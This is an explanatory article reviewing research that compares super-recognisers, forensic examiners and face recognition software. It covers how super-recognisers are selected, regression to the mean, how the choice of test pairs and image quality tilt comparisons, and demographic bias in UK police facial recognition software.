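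The comparison group was not typical of the force, because its members had volunteered and completed eight tests, and the weakest performers had already left. The gap between super-recognisers and an average Berlin officer is therefore probably wider than the one measured here.

The laboratory criteria also missed some officers who did exceptionally well on the police material. Ramon and Vowels trained a program to predict from the five police scores which officers had met the laboratory criteria. Its accuracy was 65% after adjustment for the unequal group sizes, compared with 50% for guessing. Ramon advises the Berlin police and helped develop beSure, so she has an interest in showing that a test built for police adds something, but the data are public and other researchers can check the result.

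### One test or several, memory or matching

These studies use "super-recogniser" for different kinds of people. Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021), in *When two fields collide*, trace much of the confusion to two groups of researchers with different aims. Neuropsychologists want to understand the top end of a range of ability that has face blindness at the bottom, while forensic researchers want to know whom to put in police or passport jobs. The two groups have therefore come to define super-recognisers differently and use different methods to find them.

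Researchers disagree about how many tests a person must pass to count as a super-recogniser. Many early studies used only the long Cambridge test. Ramon and Vowels favour a fixed set of three, and they criticise a 2018 comparison of people with software for accepting anyone who had scored above average on any published test. Using more tests reduces the influence of luck, but the outcome still depends on each pass mark. A score of 85 out of 102 on the long Cambridge test counted towards the label in Berlin, the strict New South Wales rule required 91, and the civilians whom Davis and colleagues tested all had at least 95. Requiring two good results out of three may not be strict. Seven of the 52 people whom Mayer and Ramon recruited as ordinary participants qualified, although only one would be expected under a 2% rule.

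The other dispute is whether the label should mean a good memory for faces or skill at matching them. The Cambridge test measures memory, so people who are excellent at comparing two photographs can fail it. People who pass it may be ordinary at matching, like the civilian who twice did badly on the Glasgow test. Bobak, Dowsett and Bate (2016), in *Solving the Border Control Problem*, gave two matching tests to seven people with extraordinary face memory. The seven did better as a group than the comparison group, but not every individual did so reliably. An officer who watches a football crowd for wanted people needs a good memory for faces, while one who checks a candidate list has both images on screen and needs matching skill.

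The accuracy reported for super-recognisers can vary with whom researchers count as one, even on the same test. Towler and colleagues, in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), gave seven super-recognisers the same candidate list test that Dunn and colleagues used. The seven averaged 76%, against 46% for students. The strict New South Wales group averaged 73% and the looser one 65%. The three super-recogniser averages differ by up to 11 points, though part of the gap may be chance because the two smaller groups had only seven and 11 members.

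The choice of test affects the accuracy figure even more. Super-recognisers score about 95% on the short Glasgow test and about 80% on the selfie and passport test. A claim that they are more or less accurate than software therefore means little unless readers know how the researchers chose the people and which test they took.

### Why selected people score lower the next time

Selecting people by their test scores also creates a problem called regression to the mean. Top scorers were, on average, luckier than the other test-takers, so their average score falls on the next test even though their ability has not changed.

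The size of the fall depends on the correlation between the two tests. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the expected result is:

expected second score = correlation × first score

Suppose a police force selects everyone who scores more than 1.7 standard deviations above average on one test. Those people will average about 2.1 standard deviations above average. If they retake the test and the correlation between the two sittings is 0.77, as it is for the short Glasgow test and its successor, they will average about 1.6, and only about 45% of them will score above 1.7 again. The correlation between a matching test and a memory test is lower, perhaps 0.5, so a group selected on one would average only about 1.05 on the other.

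A force that publishes the scores it used for selection will therefore exaggerate how good its super-recognisers are. It can avoid this by retesting them with different material and reporting only the new results, as Dunn and colleagues did. On the new tests, 10 of the 38 stayed above 1.7 standard deviations for both memory and matching, 14 did so for matching only and two for memory only. The other 12 fell below the line on both. As a group, the 38 still averaged 1.68 standard deviations above students on matching and 1.23 on memory, and all but two beat the students' average overall. Their scores fell less than the single-test calculation predicts, probably because luck affects an average of three tests less than a single score. The strict group scored higher, at 2.07 on matching and 1.68 on memory.

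In *Individuals who are 'super recognisers' show superior performance on independent measures*, Stantić, Pounder and colleagues (2025) also tested 32 super-recognisers on two matching tests that had played no part in their selection. Each had scored more than 1.96 standard deviations above average on at least two of three selection tests. On the Oxford Face Matching Test, the super-recognisers averaged 82%, against 75% for 32 people of similar age. On the short Glasgow test, they averaged 38.5 out of 40, against 33.0. Both gaps are about one standard deviation, roughly half the selection threshold. The Glasgow test's low ceiling may explain some of the smaller gap, but the Oxford test leaves plenty of room at the top. Three of the 32 super-recognisers scored no higher than the ordinary average on the Oxford test.

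The researchers also tested which abilities the super-recognisers had, since a matching test depends on seeing faces accurately as well as on deciding whether they belong to the same person. Participants rated how alike the two faces in each Oxford pair looked, and the researchers measured face perception by how far each person's ratings were from the average rating of three face recognition programs. They then compared the groups on matching after allowing for perception, and on memory after allowing for both perception and matching. Super-recognisers were better on all three.

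The memory result is weaker evidence than the others. The super-recognisers did not take a new memory test, so the researchers used their scores from the qualifying session, which include any luck that helped them qualify. Their matching scores and the Berlin officers' beSure results do not have this problem, because the super-recognisers had already qualified on the laboratory tests.

Retesting removes the bias only if nobody uses the new scores to select again. If the New South Wales force had kept only the ten people who passed both kinds of test the second time, their second scores would also have been inflated, and the force would have needed a third set of tests to measure their accuracy.

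## What happened when people and software took the same test?

Researchers began giving people and face recognition software the same pairs of photographs in about 2005. At first the people were mostly students. Super-recognisers were first included in a study published in 2018, and most claims about how software compares with the best human judges are still based on that study.

### Students against early software

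The first comparisons grew out of competitions that the US government funded for developers of face recognition software. For *Face Recognition Algorithms Surpass Humans* (2007), O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues used the hardest task from one of these competitions, matching faces across a change of lighting. One photograph in each pair had the even light of a passport picture, and the other was taken in less controlled lighting, such as in a corridor.

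The seven competing programs had scored all 128 million possible pairs in the competition's image set. No person could do that, so the researchers took a sample of 240 pairs, half of them easy and half difficult according to a simple older program. Each pair showed two white faces of the same sex, so nobody could rule out a match on sex or race alone. Forty-nine students saw each pair for two seconds and rated on a five-point scale how sure they were that the faces belonged to the same person.

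Three of the seven programs beat the students on the difficult pairs, and six beat them on the easy ones. The two-second limit does not seem to have put the students at a disadvantage, because 22 others who had unlimited time did no better. Accuracy didn't drop much until the researchers cut the time to half a second.

Although the software could beat students, it was still poor by practical standards. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the middle-ranking program recognised only 42% of the same-person pairs in the full competition, compared with 91% when both photographs had controlled lighting.

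In *Comparing Face Recognition Algorithms to Humans on Challenging Tasks* (2012), Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues used frontal photographs with more natural variation, including changes of hairstyle, expression and hats. They sorted the pairs into three levels by how difficult they were for software. The software did better than people on the first two levels and equally well on the hardest.

Phillips and O'Toole (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Computer Performance Across Face Recognition Experiments*, reviewed the results of the competitions. Software was consistently ahead on frontal still photographs, and people were ahead on video and on difficult stills. The finding that people were ahead seems to conflict with the 2012 result, in which software never fell behind. The likely explanation is that "difficult" covered different things. By 2014 researchers had also tested people on a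 set of pairs that the leading software of 2006 had got wrong every time, and almost anyone would compare well with software on those pairs.

A year later, Phillips and O'Toole (2015), in *Evaluating automatic face recognition systems with human benchmarks*, judged that software performed as well as people on unfamiliar faces but not on familiar ones. All these comparisons used software that predated the spread of neural networks, and nobody had yet tested software against forensic examiners or super-recognisers.

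### The 2018 comparison

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, gave the same 20 pairs of photographs to 184 people and four neural networks. Twelve of the pairs showed the same person twice, and the other eight showed two different people. Because the split was uneven, participants could not work out the last answers by elimination. The test had only 20 pairs because facial examiners had told the researchers that they would compare that many over three months, at the pace of ordinary casework.

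The photographs showed people at the University of Notre Dame facing roughly towards the camera, indoors and outdoors, over a single academic year. The researchers chose the pairs because they had been difficult for earlier participants and older software.

Five groups of people took part:

- **57 facial examiners** from five continents.
- **30 facial reviewers** from two continents.
- **13 super-recognisers**, who had either qualified on a standard face recognition test or worked as super-recognisers, for example at the Metropolitan Police.
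- **53 fingerprint examiners**, who have forensic training but no special experience with faces.
- **31 undergraduate students**, who stood in for the general public.

Participants rated each pair on a seven-point scale modelled on those examiners use at work. A rating of +3 meant "the observations strongly support that it is the same person", −3 meant that they strongly supported its being different people, and 0 meant that the evidence supported neither. The students worked through the pairs in one session, but everybody else had three months. Examiners and reviewers worked in their own laboratories with their usual tools, while super-recognisers and fingerprint examiners could use whatever image software they had on their computers.

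Anyone could download the oldest of the four networks, from 2015. Some of the study's researchers had built the other three, and their university was filing for a patent on parts of the two newest. The researchers checked that no network had trained on photographs from the collection used in the test.

| Group | People | Median AUC | Share scoring above the 95th percentile of students | Share beating the best network |
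|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% | 35% |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% | 13% |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% | 23% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% | not given |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | not given | not given |

The 2015 network had an AUC of 0.68, the same as the median student. The 2016 network scored 0.76, level with the fingerprint examiners. The two 2017 networks scored 0.85 and 0.96, and the higher score was slightly above the median facial examiner's.

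The best network scored only slightly higher than the median examiner, and the test was short. Its twelve same-person pairs and eight different-person pairs allow 12 × 8 = 96 comparisons between the two kinds. The best network's AUC of 0.96 means that it gave the same-person pair the higher score in 92 of them. The median examiner managed the equivalent of about 89, the median super-recogniser about 80 and the median student about 65. A handful of awkward photographs could therefore have reversed the order of the best network and the median examiner. The researchers set no threshold for the software, so it gave no same-or-different answers to mark, and 0.96 does not mean that it got 96% of the pairs right.

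Individuals also varied widely around these medians. Every specialist group had at least one member who scored below the median student, and every group except the students had at least one who separated the pairs perfectly. Of the 100 specialists, 27 beat the best network (20 examiners, four reviewers and three super-recognisers). Replacing an average specialist with this software would therefore have raised a police force's accuracy slightly, but replacing its best specialists would have lowered it.

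### What 13 super-recognisers can show

The table seems to rank super-recognisers third among the specialists, ten points behind examiners. But Phillips and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three specialist groups, and with 13 super-recognisers they were unlikely to find one. Comparing groups of 57 and 13 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is at least this many standard deviations wide:

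(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/57 + 1/13) ≈ 0.86

Real gaps smaller than that could go unnoticed, so the result does not show whether super-recognisers are as good as examiners or worse.

The comparison with software is just as uncertain. If the 13 super-recognisers are a random sample, the true median of the group they come from lies between their third-lowest and third-highest scores about 98% of the time. Three of them beat the best network, so that range extends above the network's score of 0.96. The typical super-recogniser might have matched the best software of 2017 or been well behind it.

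The 13 super-recognisers were not a random sample either. Ramon and Vowels criticised the study's loose definition of super-recognisers. Such a definition would tend to admit some weaker performers, and at least one of the 13 did worse than the median student.

The time allowed may have mattered too. In the New South Wales study, examiners caught up with super-recognisers only when they had the longer viewing time, so a limit of three months probably suited examiners best. An operator with a long candidate list has far less time.

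As a group, the 13 super-recognisers did better than both the fingerprint examiners (p = 0.017) and the students (p = 0.0005), without any professional training in comparing faces. A larger comparison in 2023 used 37 super-recognisers, ten open-source networks and a different set of 20 pairs. The average AUC was about 0.88 for both people and software, which suggests that super-recognisers and the open-source software of that period were about equally accurate on short tests of hard photographs.

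### Confident mistakes

Phillips and colleagues counted how often people gave the most confident ratings and were wrong, because a court or a detective is most likely to act on a confident opinion. The 57 examiners gave +3, the strongest "same person" rating, in about four of their 456 judgements of eight different-person pairs (0.9%, with an upper confidence limit of 2.2%). They gave −3, the strongest "different people" rating, in about 12 of their 684 judgements of same-person pairs (1.8%, with an upper limit of 3.0%).

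Reviewers made confident mistakes at similar rates. Super-recognisers gave +3 to photographs of different people about as rarely as the professionals did, but they were more likely to say confidently that two photographs of one person showed two people. Students made confident mistakes far more often than any of the specialists.

The super-recognisers' false match rate is based on only 104 judgements, so a single mistake changes it by about one percentage point. Even a group that made no false matches in 104 judgements could have a true rate of nearly 3%.

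The rate of confident errors also depends on how willing people are to give confident ratings. The 140 forensic professionals, including the fingerprint examiners, used the ends of the scale less often than the 44 super-recognisers and students. An examiner who never gives a +3 cannot make an error at that rating, however accurate they are. Phillips and colleagues suggest that forensic training of any kind may teach this caution. It would be valuable in court, but it is different from telling faces apart more accurately.

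The study has no equivalent figure for software, because the researchers set no threshold for it.

### Faces behind masks

The comparison in *Face masks and fake masks* (Ritchie, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) included ten times as many super-recognisers and defined them far more strictly. To qualify, a person needed a perfect score on the short Glasgow test, at least 95 out of 102 on the long Cambridge test and at least 33 out of 40 on the Kent Face Matching Test. The researchers tested 136 such people and 175 typical viewers, who had scored close to average on the same three tests.

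Sixty volunteers had sent in photographs of themselves with and without face coverings. One photograph in each pair showed a bare face. The other showed a bare face, a face with a digitally added surgical mask, or a face wearing a real mask. Each participant judged 60 pairs, 20 of each type.

The super-recognisers averaged 54 correct answers out of 60 and the typical viewers 48. Scores ranged from 44 to 60 for super-recognisers and from 37 to 57 for typical viewers, so some super-recognisers did no better than a good typical viewer. Across both groups, sensitivity (d') fell from 2.45 for bare faces to 2.05 for digital masks and 1.90 for real masks. Masks reduced performance by about the same amount in both groups, so the super-recognisers kept their lead.

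Ritchie and colleagues then ran the same photographs through four neural networks. Two were unpublished research systems from Imperial College London and the University of Surrey. The other two, FaceNet and ArcFace, were older networks that had once been among the best. Unlike the 2018 study, this one used the developers' recommended thresholds, so the software's output was either "same" or "different".

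Neither research system made a mistake on bare faces, and at least one super-recogniser made none on the whole test. All four networks did worse with real masks than with digital ones, as people did. A mask on one face makes the two images less alike, which lowers the similarity score. With the threshold unchanged, the software therefore answered "different" more often and was more likely to miss a true match.

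The researchers also tried adding a digital mask to the bare face, so that both images had one. This helped the two research systems but not the older networks, which became much more likely to declare a match, apparently because two masked faces look alike.

Anyone who compares the sensitivity figures for people and software directly will go wrong, because they have different ceilings. A perfect score would give an infinite d', so researchers conventionally treat it as if it contained half an error. Each person judged ten same-person and ten different-person pairs of each type, and each network judged 60 of each. The highest possible values are:

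- for a person, z(0.95) − z(0.05) = 3.29
- for a network, z(0.9917) − z(0.0083) = 4.79

A person and a network that both made no mistakes would appear 1.5 points apart on a chart only because the network judged more pairs.

### Where the software stands now

The 20 pairs from 2018 soon became too easy for some software. In July 2019, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) published results for the same pairs in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, using programs that developers submit to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some programs scored every same-person pair above every different-person pair, which is an AUC of 1. Others did not, in some cases because they failed to find a face in one of the photographs. Grother and colleagues warned that a larger or different set of pairs might change the results substantially.

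A perfect score on 20 pairs is also easier to reach than it sounds. It means that some threshold would have sorted every pair correctly, but an operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the answers.

NIST's main tests are much larger, and in them the accuracy of software depended strongly on the type of photograph. The best program in the 2019 report missed 0.36% of pairs of mugshots showing the same person, at a false match rate of one in 100,000. On images from investigations into the sexual exploitation of children, the best program missed 30%, even at a false match rate a thousand times higher. Those images show children from infancy to late adolescence in any position, often with hair or hands across the face. They are real investigative material, though they differ from footage of an adult shoplifter. Mugshots taken from the front are the easiest images police have to match.

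Software has improved since. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, a program from the French company Idemia reached 99.88% accuracy in February 2023 in a search test that used 12 million mugshots, or about one failure in every 830 attempts.

More recent reports mostly concern rankings, which don't show how often the top programs fail. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its software had achieved top performance in NIST's latest search test. In March 2026 Biometric Update reported that a new program from the American company ROC had the fourth-lowest miss rate when comparing two mugshots, but came 14th when one photograph showed a face turned by 45 degrees or more. A police force that chose software by its mugshot ranking might not get the best product for camera footage.

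People do not take NIST's tests because the tests are too large. The mugshot results in the 2019 report came from roughly 100 million different-person pairs. At five seconds a pair, about the pace of volunteers on the short Glasgow test, one person would need nearly 16 years without a break. That is why software has a measured false match rate of one in 100,000, while the human figures in the 2018 study came from eight different-person pairs per participant.

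No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared current commercial software with super-recognisers. Two recent projects come close to making this comparison.

*The science behind people who never forget a face* (Gilbert, 2025) describes the first study, in which James Dunn's team at UNSW in Sydney used neural networks to find out what makes super-recognisers good. According to Biometric Update, the team tracked the eyes of 37 super-recognisers and 68 ordinary observers while they looked at faces. The researchers then reconstructed the visual information each person had taken in and gave it to nine existing networks. All nine matched faces more accurately with the parts super-recognisers had looked at than with the parts ordinary observers had looked at, even when the total amount of visual information was the same. Super-recognisers therefore seem to pick out more useful parts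 of a face. The experiment used the networks to measure how useful those parts were, and was not designed to show whether networks or people were better at matching.

The second project did compare people with current software. Roddel (2026), in *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are*, reports that researchers at the University of Notre Dame tested commercial and open-source products against human judges. The university's Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society gives the number of judges as 4,000. Neither these judges nor the volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues were chosen as super-recognisers.

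Comparing software's lead over ordinary people with super-recognisers' lead over them shows who is ahead only if both leads come from the same photographs, because both vary from test to test.

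## Do the chosen faces and images favour one side?

Whoever picks the pairs for a test can unintentionally decide which side wins. Researchers rarely use a random sample, because most strangers look so different that almost everyone can tell them apart. Suppose one judge is right on 99% of random pairs and another on 99.9%. On a 20-pair test, the weaker judge would get a perfect score about 82% of the time and the stronger one 98%, so they would usually tie. Hard pairs separate judges in far fewer trials, but a pair that is hard for one judge may be easy for another.

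### How the choice of pairs decides the winner

Imagine that a person and a program judge the same 1,000 pairs and each gets 900 right. Their errors are independent, meaning that the person is no more likely to be wrong on pairs the program got wrong than on any others. Both are then right on 810 pairs and both wrong on 10. On 90 pairs only the program is wrong, and on another 90 only the person is. A researcher who wants a harder test could keep only some of the pairs:

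| Pairs the researcher keeps | Number | Person's score | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Those the program got wrong | 100 | 90% | 0% |
| Those the person got wrong | 100 | 0% | 90% |
| Those at least one of them got wrong | 190 | 47% | 47% |

The person and the program are equally good throughout. Keeping the pairs that either of them got wrong makes their scores equal again, but that 47% score does not measure how often they are right on ordinary pairs.

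Real errors are not fully independent, since blurred photographs are hard for both people and software, and the more the errors overlap, the smaller the swing. Researchers also tend to choose pairs with one program and then test a newer one, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. Suppose the newer program gets only 50 of the 1,000 pairs wrong, and 40 of those are among the 100 that the old program got wrong. On those 100 pairs, the newer program would score 60% and the person 90%, although the program is more accurate over all 1,000.

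### Who found the 2018 pairs hard

Phillips and colleagues used both software and human results to select the 20 pairs for their 2018 comparison of software with examiners, super-recognisers and students. They started with 9,307 photographs of 507 people and used three leading programs from a 2006 competition to sort pairs of photographs into three levels of difficulty. Students had already judged pairs from the two hardest levels in earlier experiments. The researchers kept the 168 pairs that the best quarter of those students most often got wrong.

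They drew a separate pool from pairs on which the 2006 software had failed completely, scoring every same-person pair as less similar than every different-person pair (an AUC of 0). They then sorted both pools by how hard facial examiners had found the pairs in a test with a 30-second limit, and took 12 pairs from the students' pool and eight from the software's.

Phillips and colleagues wanted pairs that would challenge the specialists without reducing the students to guessing. Examiners were willing to compare only 20 pairs, so there was no room for easy ones. None of the screening used neural networks, the kind of software the study went on to test. They chose twelve of the pairs because people like the participants had got them wrong, which probably helped the software. The other eight would have disadvantaged the networks only if the networks shared the weaknesses of the 2006 programs,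 and a single AUC for all 20 pairs does not show whether they did. The best network's lead over the median examiner was so small that even a slight bias in the choice of pairs could have produced it or hidden a larger lead.

### When a program takes a test built from its own mistakes

A later experiment shows how large the effect can be. In *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification* (2023), Jeckeln, Yavuzcan and colleagues wanted a hard test with equal numbers of Black and White faces. They used ArcFace, an open-source network from 2019, to find 83 pairs of photographs that either showed different people but scored as alike, or showed the same person but scored as unlike. They gave these pairs to 37 volunteers and kept the 20 that misled them most, ten of Black faces and ten of White faces.

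On those 20 pairs ArcFace had an AUC of 0.20 for Black faces and 0.12 for White faces. These scores are far below guessing, so the network was ranking most of the pairs the wrong way round. The 105 untrained people who took the test had median AUCs between 0.60 and 0.67. Two commercial programs, from Idemia and Rank One Computing, made no mistakes on the same pairs, so ArcFace's low scores don't show that ordinary people are better than software in general.

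The perfect scores are good evidence that the commercial programs beat untrained people on frontal photographs, since choosing pairs that ArcFace got wrong gave the programs no obvious help. The size of their lead is less reliable. The researchers chose the pairs partly because people got them wrong, and their reported scores for 105 people included the 37 volunteers who had helped to choose the pairs. Any bad luck those 37 had on these pairs therefore lowered the reported human scores.

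Jeckeln and colleagues also tested nearly all the same volunteers on the 20 pairs from 2018, which these volunteers had not helped choose. The volunteers' median AUC was 0.60, somewhat below that of the 2018 students, and both commercial programs again scored 1.

### Why the Berlin police chose software's mistakes

The Berlin police test, on which super-recognisers outscored other officers, deliberately used the same method, taking its wrong answers from an open-source program's false matches. Ramon and Vowels explain that the method does not rely on a researcher to pick lookalikes, and that it makes the line-ups plausible and about equally hard within each subtest. Most importantly, they say, it identifies officers who avoid the program's mistakes and can therefore complement it.

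This is a sensible way to choose people who will check software's results, because an operator with a candidate list sees only faces that software has found similar. It would be a poor test of whether officers are better than software, because the program that supplied the wrong answers would inevitably do badly on them, while another program might not make the same mistakes. Ramon and Vowels do not compare officers with software, and they say it is still unknown how super-recognisers perform against it. Data protection rules prevent the Berlin police from sharing the images, so other researchers cannot use them to answer the question.

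### Clear photographs and camera frames

Image quality can also favour one side. The most common measure of a face's resolution is the number of pixels between the centres of the pupils. This distance was about 200 pixels in the National Physical Laboratory's tests of UK police software. According to a 2025 forensic guidance document, software typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels, while a European standard for security cameras sets a minimum of 25.

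*Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) tested face matching below that range. The researchers paired each police mugshot of a Black or White man with a second mugshot, then reduced one photograph in each pair to between 30 and 5 pixels. One hundred untrained students and university employees judged 320 pairs, 64 at each resolution, with up to 15 seconds for each. The researchers scored a version of ArcFace on the same pairs, at a threshold meant to give a false match rate of one in 10,000.

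| Pixels between the pupils | People: share correct | Software: share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 26.6% |

The software was far more accurate than people down to 10 pixels, by which point people were right just half the time. Yet their confidence fell only from 79% at 30 pixels to 71% at 5, on a scale from 0% (always unsure) to 100% (always certain). An officer who feels sure about a tiny, blurred face may therefore do little better than chance.

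At 5 pixels people did better than the software, but both did worse than guessing, so neither should be used at that resolution. People seem to have scored so low partly because the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. The software had no such option, yet it got only 17 of 64 pairs right, probably because of how the researchers chose the pairs. To imitate the lookalikes on a candidate list, they had used ArcFace to find different men whom it scored as alike and photographs of the same man that it scored as unlike. At 5 pixels almost nothing was left except a rough resemblance, which in these pairs suggested the wrong answer.

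The same choice affected the false match rate. At 30 pixels, the software wrongly matched two of the 32 different-person pairs, more than 600 times the rate the researchers had set the threshold for. The lower resolution may explain some of the difference. But a false match rate measured on random pairs will always be too low for lookalikes, and police operators mostly see lookalikes.

Apart from their low resolution, these images were also much better than most camera footage. The men faced the camera in even light, and the researchers removed any photograph with an odd pose or something covering the face. Real footage combines low resolution with blur, compression, shadow and a view from above, and the software's lead at 10 pixels may disappear when all these conditions are combined.

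Trained people lose accuracy on poor-quality images as well. Merino and colleagues describe an experiment by Norell and colleagues in which 17 forensic experts compared studio photographs with surveillance images. The experts were right 94% to 99% of the time on the highest-quality images but 45% to 54% of the time on the lowest.

These comparisons largely leave out camera angle. The 2018 pairs, the 2023 pairs and the low-resolution pairs all show faces from roughly the front. People and software both do worse when a head is turned, but separate tests with different photographs cannot show whose accuracy drops more. Phillips and colleagues called for new tests with other viewpoints, poor images and video.

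The test images for UK police software were cleaner still. The photographer retook any picture that was out of focus or showed the volunteer with closed eyes, except for the selfies, which volunteers took themselves. Investigators cannot retake a poor image of a suspect. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results says that police usually get their images from security cameras, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, says the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that some users had uploaded blurred images and images containing several faces.

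Gallery photographs can be poor too. A review of Police Scotland's use of the technology, quoted by Computer Weekly, found that the national database's face search could not use "a sizeable portion" of the force's custody images. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 57 matches or leads from 3,813 searches of that database, about 1.5%. The software's near-perfect laboratory result came only from searches for people who were in the gallery. Many of the people Police Scotland was looking for probably were not, so the figures do not show how much of the gap between the laboratory and police results comes from image quality.

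### Hair, build, time and tools

When people match strangers' faces, they rely heavily on hair, ears and the outline of the head, and even more when the eyes, nose and mouth are unclear. Face recognition software isolates the face before comparing it, so it may never use these cues. In a study by Keval and Sasse, reviewed by Merino and colleagues, participants who compared photographs with low-quality security footage said they relied mainly on these outer features, particularly for people with darker skin.

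Body build may have helped people in the 2018 test. Phillips and colleagues took the eight pairs that the 2006 software had got wrong from a 2013 paper by Rice and others, *Unaware person recognition from the body when face identification fails*. As its title suggests, people can use the body to recognise somebody without realising it. The 2018 photographs seem to have included more than the face, so participants could have used a person's neck or shoulders. If they did, the study compared people recognising a whole person with software recognising a face.

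Whether cues outside the face make a test unfair depends on the job. An officer who watches footage of a robbery may legitimately use the robber's build and walk. An operator with a custody photograph sees little more than a head and shoulders, and the photograph may have been taken years earlier, when the person's hair was different. If researchers photograph the same person twice within a few days, hair is a much better clue in the test than it would be in a case.

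The students in the 2018 study had neither the three months nor the image tools that the specialists had, so their lower scores reflect their working conditions as well as their ability. The 15-second limit in the low-resolution study probably mattered less, because people took four to six seconds on average to answer.

Software needs no extra time, but it sometimes gets human help. The National Physical Laboratory reviewed 28 photographs for which the search results looked wrong, for instance because the software could not find the eyes. A person could then mark the eyes by hand and run the search again. Police operators can do the same, so the test was realistic, but its results do not measure the software alone.

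### Photographs the software may have seen before

A network trained on photographs of someone in the test has an advantage in recognising that person, much as an officer does with a face he knows. Phillips and colleagues checked their networks' training data for this reason, because the people in their study were matching strangers and the software might otherwise have had this advantage.

Outsiders find it hard to check whether a commercial program was trained on the test images, because developers seldom publish their training data. Jeckeln and colleagues report no such check on the two programs that scored perfectly. Their photographs came from a University of Notre Dame collection. The university licenses images to other researchers, so a developer could have obtained some, but there is no evidence that either company did.

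Tests with celebrities carry a greater risk, because developers have often trained networks on web photographs of famous people. The card-sorting test that Berlin officers took uses pictures of two Dutch celebrities, so it may suit German officers who have never seen them, but it would be a poor test for software. The volunteers in the National Physical Laboratory's tests were police cadets and people from agencies for actors and extras, who may have more photographs online than most people.

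### Whose faces are in the test

People tend to recognise faces of their own ethnic group better than others, which psychologists call the other-race effect. Jeckeln and colleagues cite a 2019 US government evaluation in which nearly all of 189 programs were also more accurate for some races than others, though not always for the same ones. They also describe a 2011 study that tested one combination of Western programs and another of East Asian programs. Each combination did better on faces from its own region. People showed the same pattern, but their accuracy fell much less on faces from the other region, and they were more accurate than the software of that time on both sets of faces.

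The 20 pairs from 2018 contain 18 pairs of White faces and two of East Asian faces, so their results show very little about other ethnic groups. The 2023 test fixed that imbalance but could not show whether people or software treat ethnic groups more evenly, because the researchers chose the final pairs so that Black and White volunteers would find Black and White faces equally hard. This removed any other-race effect in advance. Another open-source network they tried had an AUC of 1 on the White faces and 0.72 on the Black faces, though there were only ten pairs of each.

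The best evidence on police software comes from the National Physical Laboratory. It tested Cognitec, the program then used to search the Police National Database, with 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 30,000 photographs from each of six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women. The first column of figures below gives the share of searches that returned at least one wrong person when the right person was not in the gallery. The second gives the share that found the right person when that person was in it, at a stricter threshold that produced no wrong candidates for any group.

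| Group | Wrong person returned (threshold 0.8) | Right person found (threshold 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 86.9% |
| Men | 1.5% | 90.8% |
| Women | 3.8% | 92.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |

A Black woman who was not in the gallery was about 25 times as likely as a Black man to produce a false match at the lower threshold. The group included only 60 Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%, but even 5% is far above the rate for White volunteers. A test that used only men, like the low-resolution study, would have missed this difference. The false match rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

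The mix of faces also changes the average rate of false matches. The laboratory calculated that, at a looser threshold of 0.7, the same software would return somebody in 34% of searches for absent people if the probes came equally from the six groups, but in only 13% if the probes followed police arrest figures, in which most people are White men.

The Home Office says that at the setting police were using, when the right person was in the gallery, the software found them in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's tests, it reached that level only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups were large. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces pressed for the biased version after complaining that a more accurate one gave them fewer potential suspects.

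Replacement software did much better on the same photographs. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the software made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on its own scale. But at a higher threshold of 7,727, results differed between groups, and the software found the right person in 95.3% of searches for Black men and 90.2% of searches for Black women.

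Blurred or badly lit probes tend to lower the scores of true matches, and the laboratory warned that police might have to adjust the threshold to suit the images. Doing so could take them outside the range in which the groups did equally well. The perfect result therefore applies to clear photographs of cooperative volunteers, and the differences might return with doorbell footage. In November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, the inspectorate reported that the software used in police searches was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

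The Home Office relies on trained operators and investigating officers to reject incorrect matches. The laboratory tested only the software, so its results do not show whether those people correct the software's bias. Operators could add to that bias, since the other-race effect would make some of them worst at judging the faces the software most often gets wrong.

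## Which errors should count, and how much?

Even a test with realistic photographs and a balanced mix of faces produces two error rates each for super-recognisers and software, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Whichever misses fewer people may also wrongly match more innocent ones. Which did better then depends on how often the work involves pairs of photographs of the same person or of different people, and how much harm each kind of error does.

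### What AUC leaves out

Phillips and colleagues compared people with software by AUC, which needs no threshold, but a police force must set a threshold to use the software. AUC is the share of same-person pairs that a person or program correctly identifies, averaged evenly over every false match rate from 0% to 100%. A force that would never accept a false match rate above 0.1% uses only the first thousandth of that range, and performance there can change the AUC by at most 0.001.

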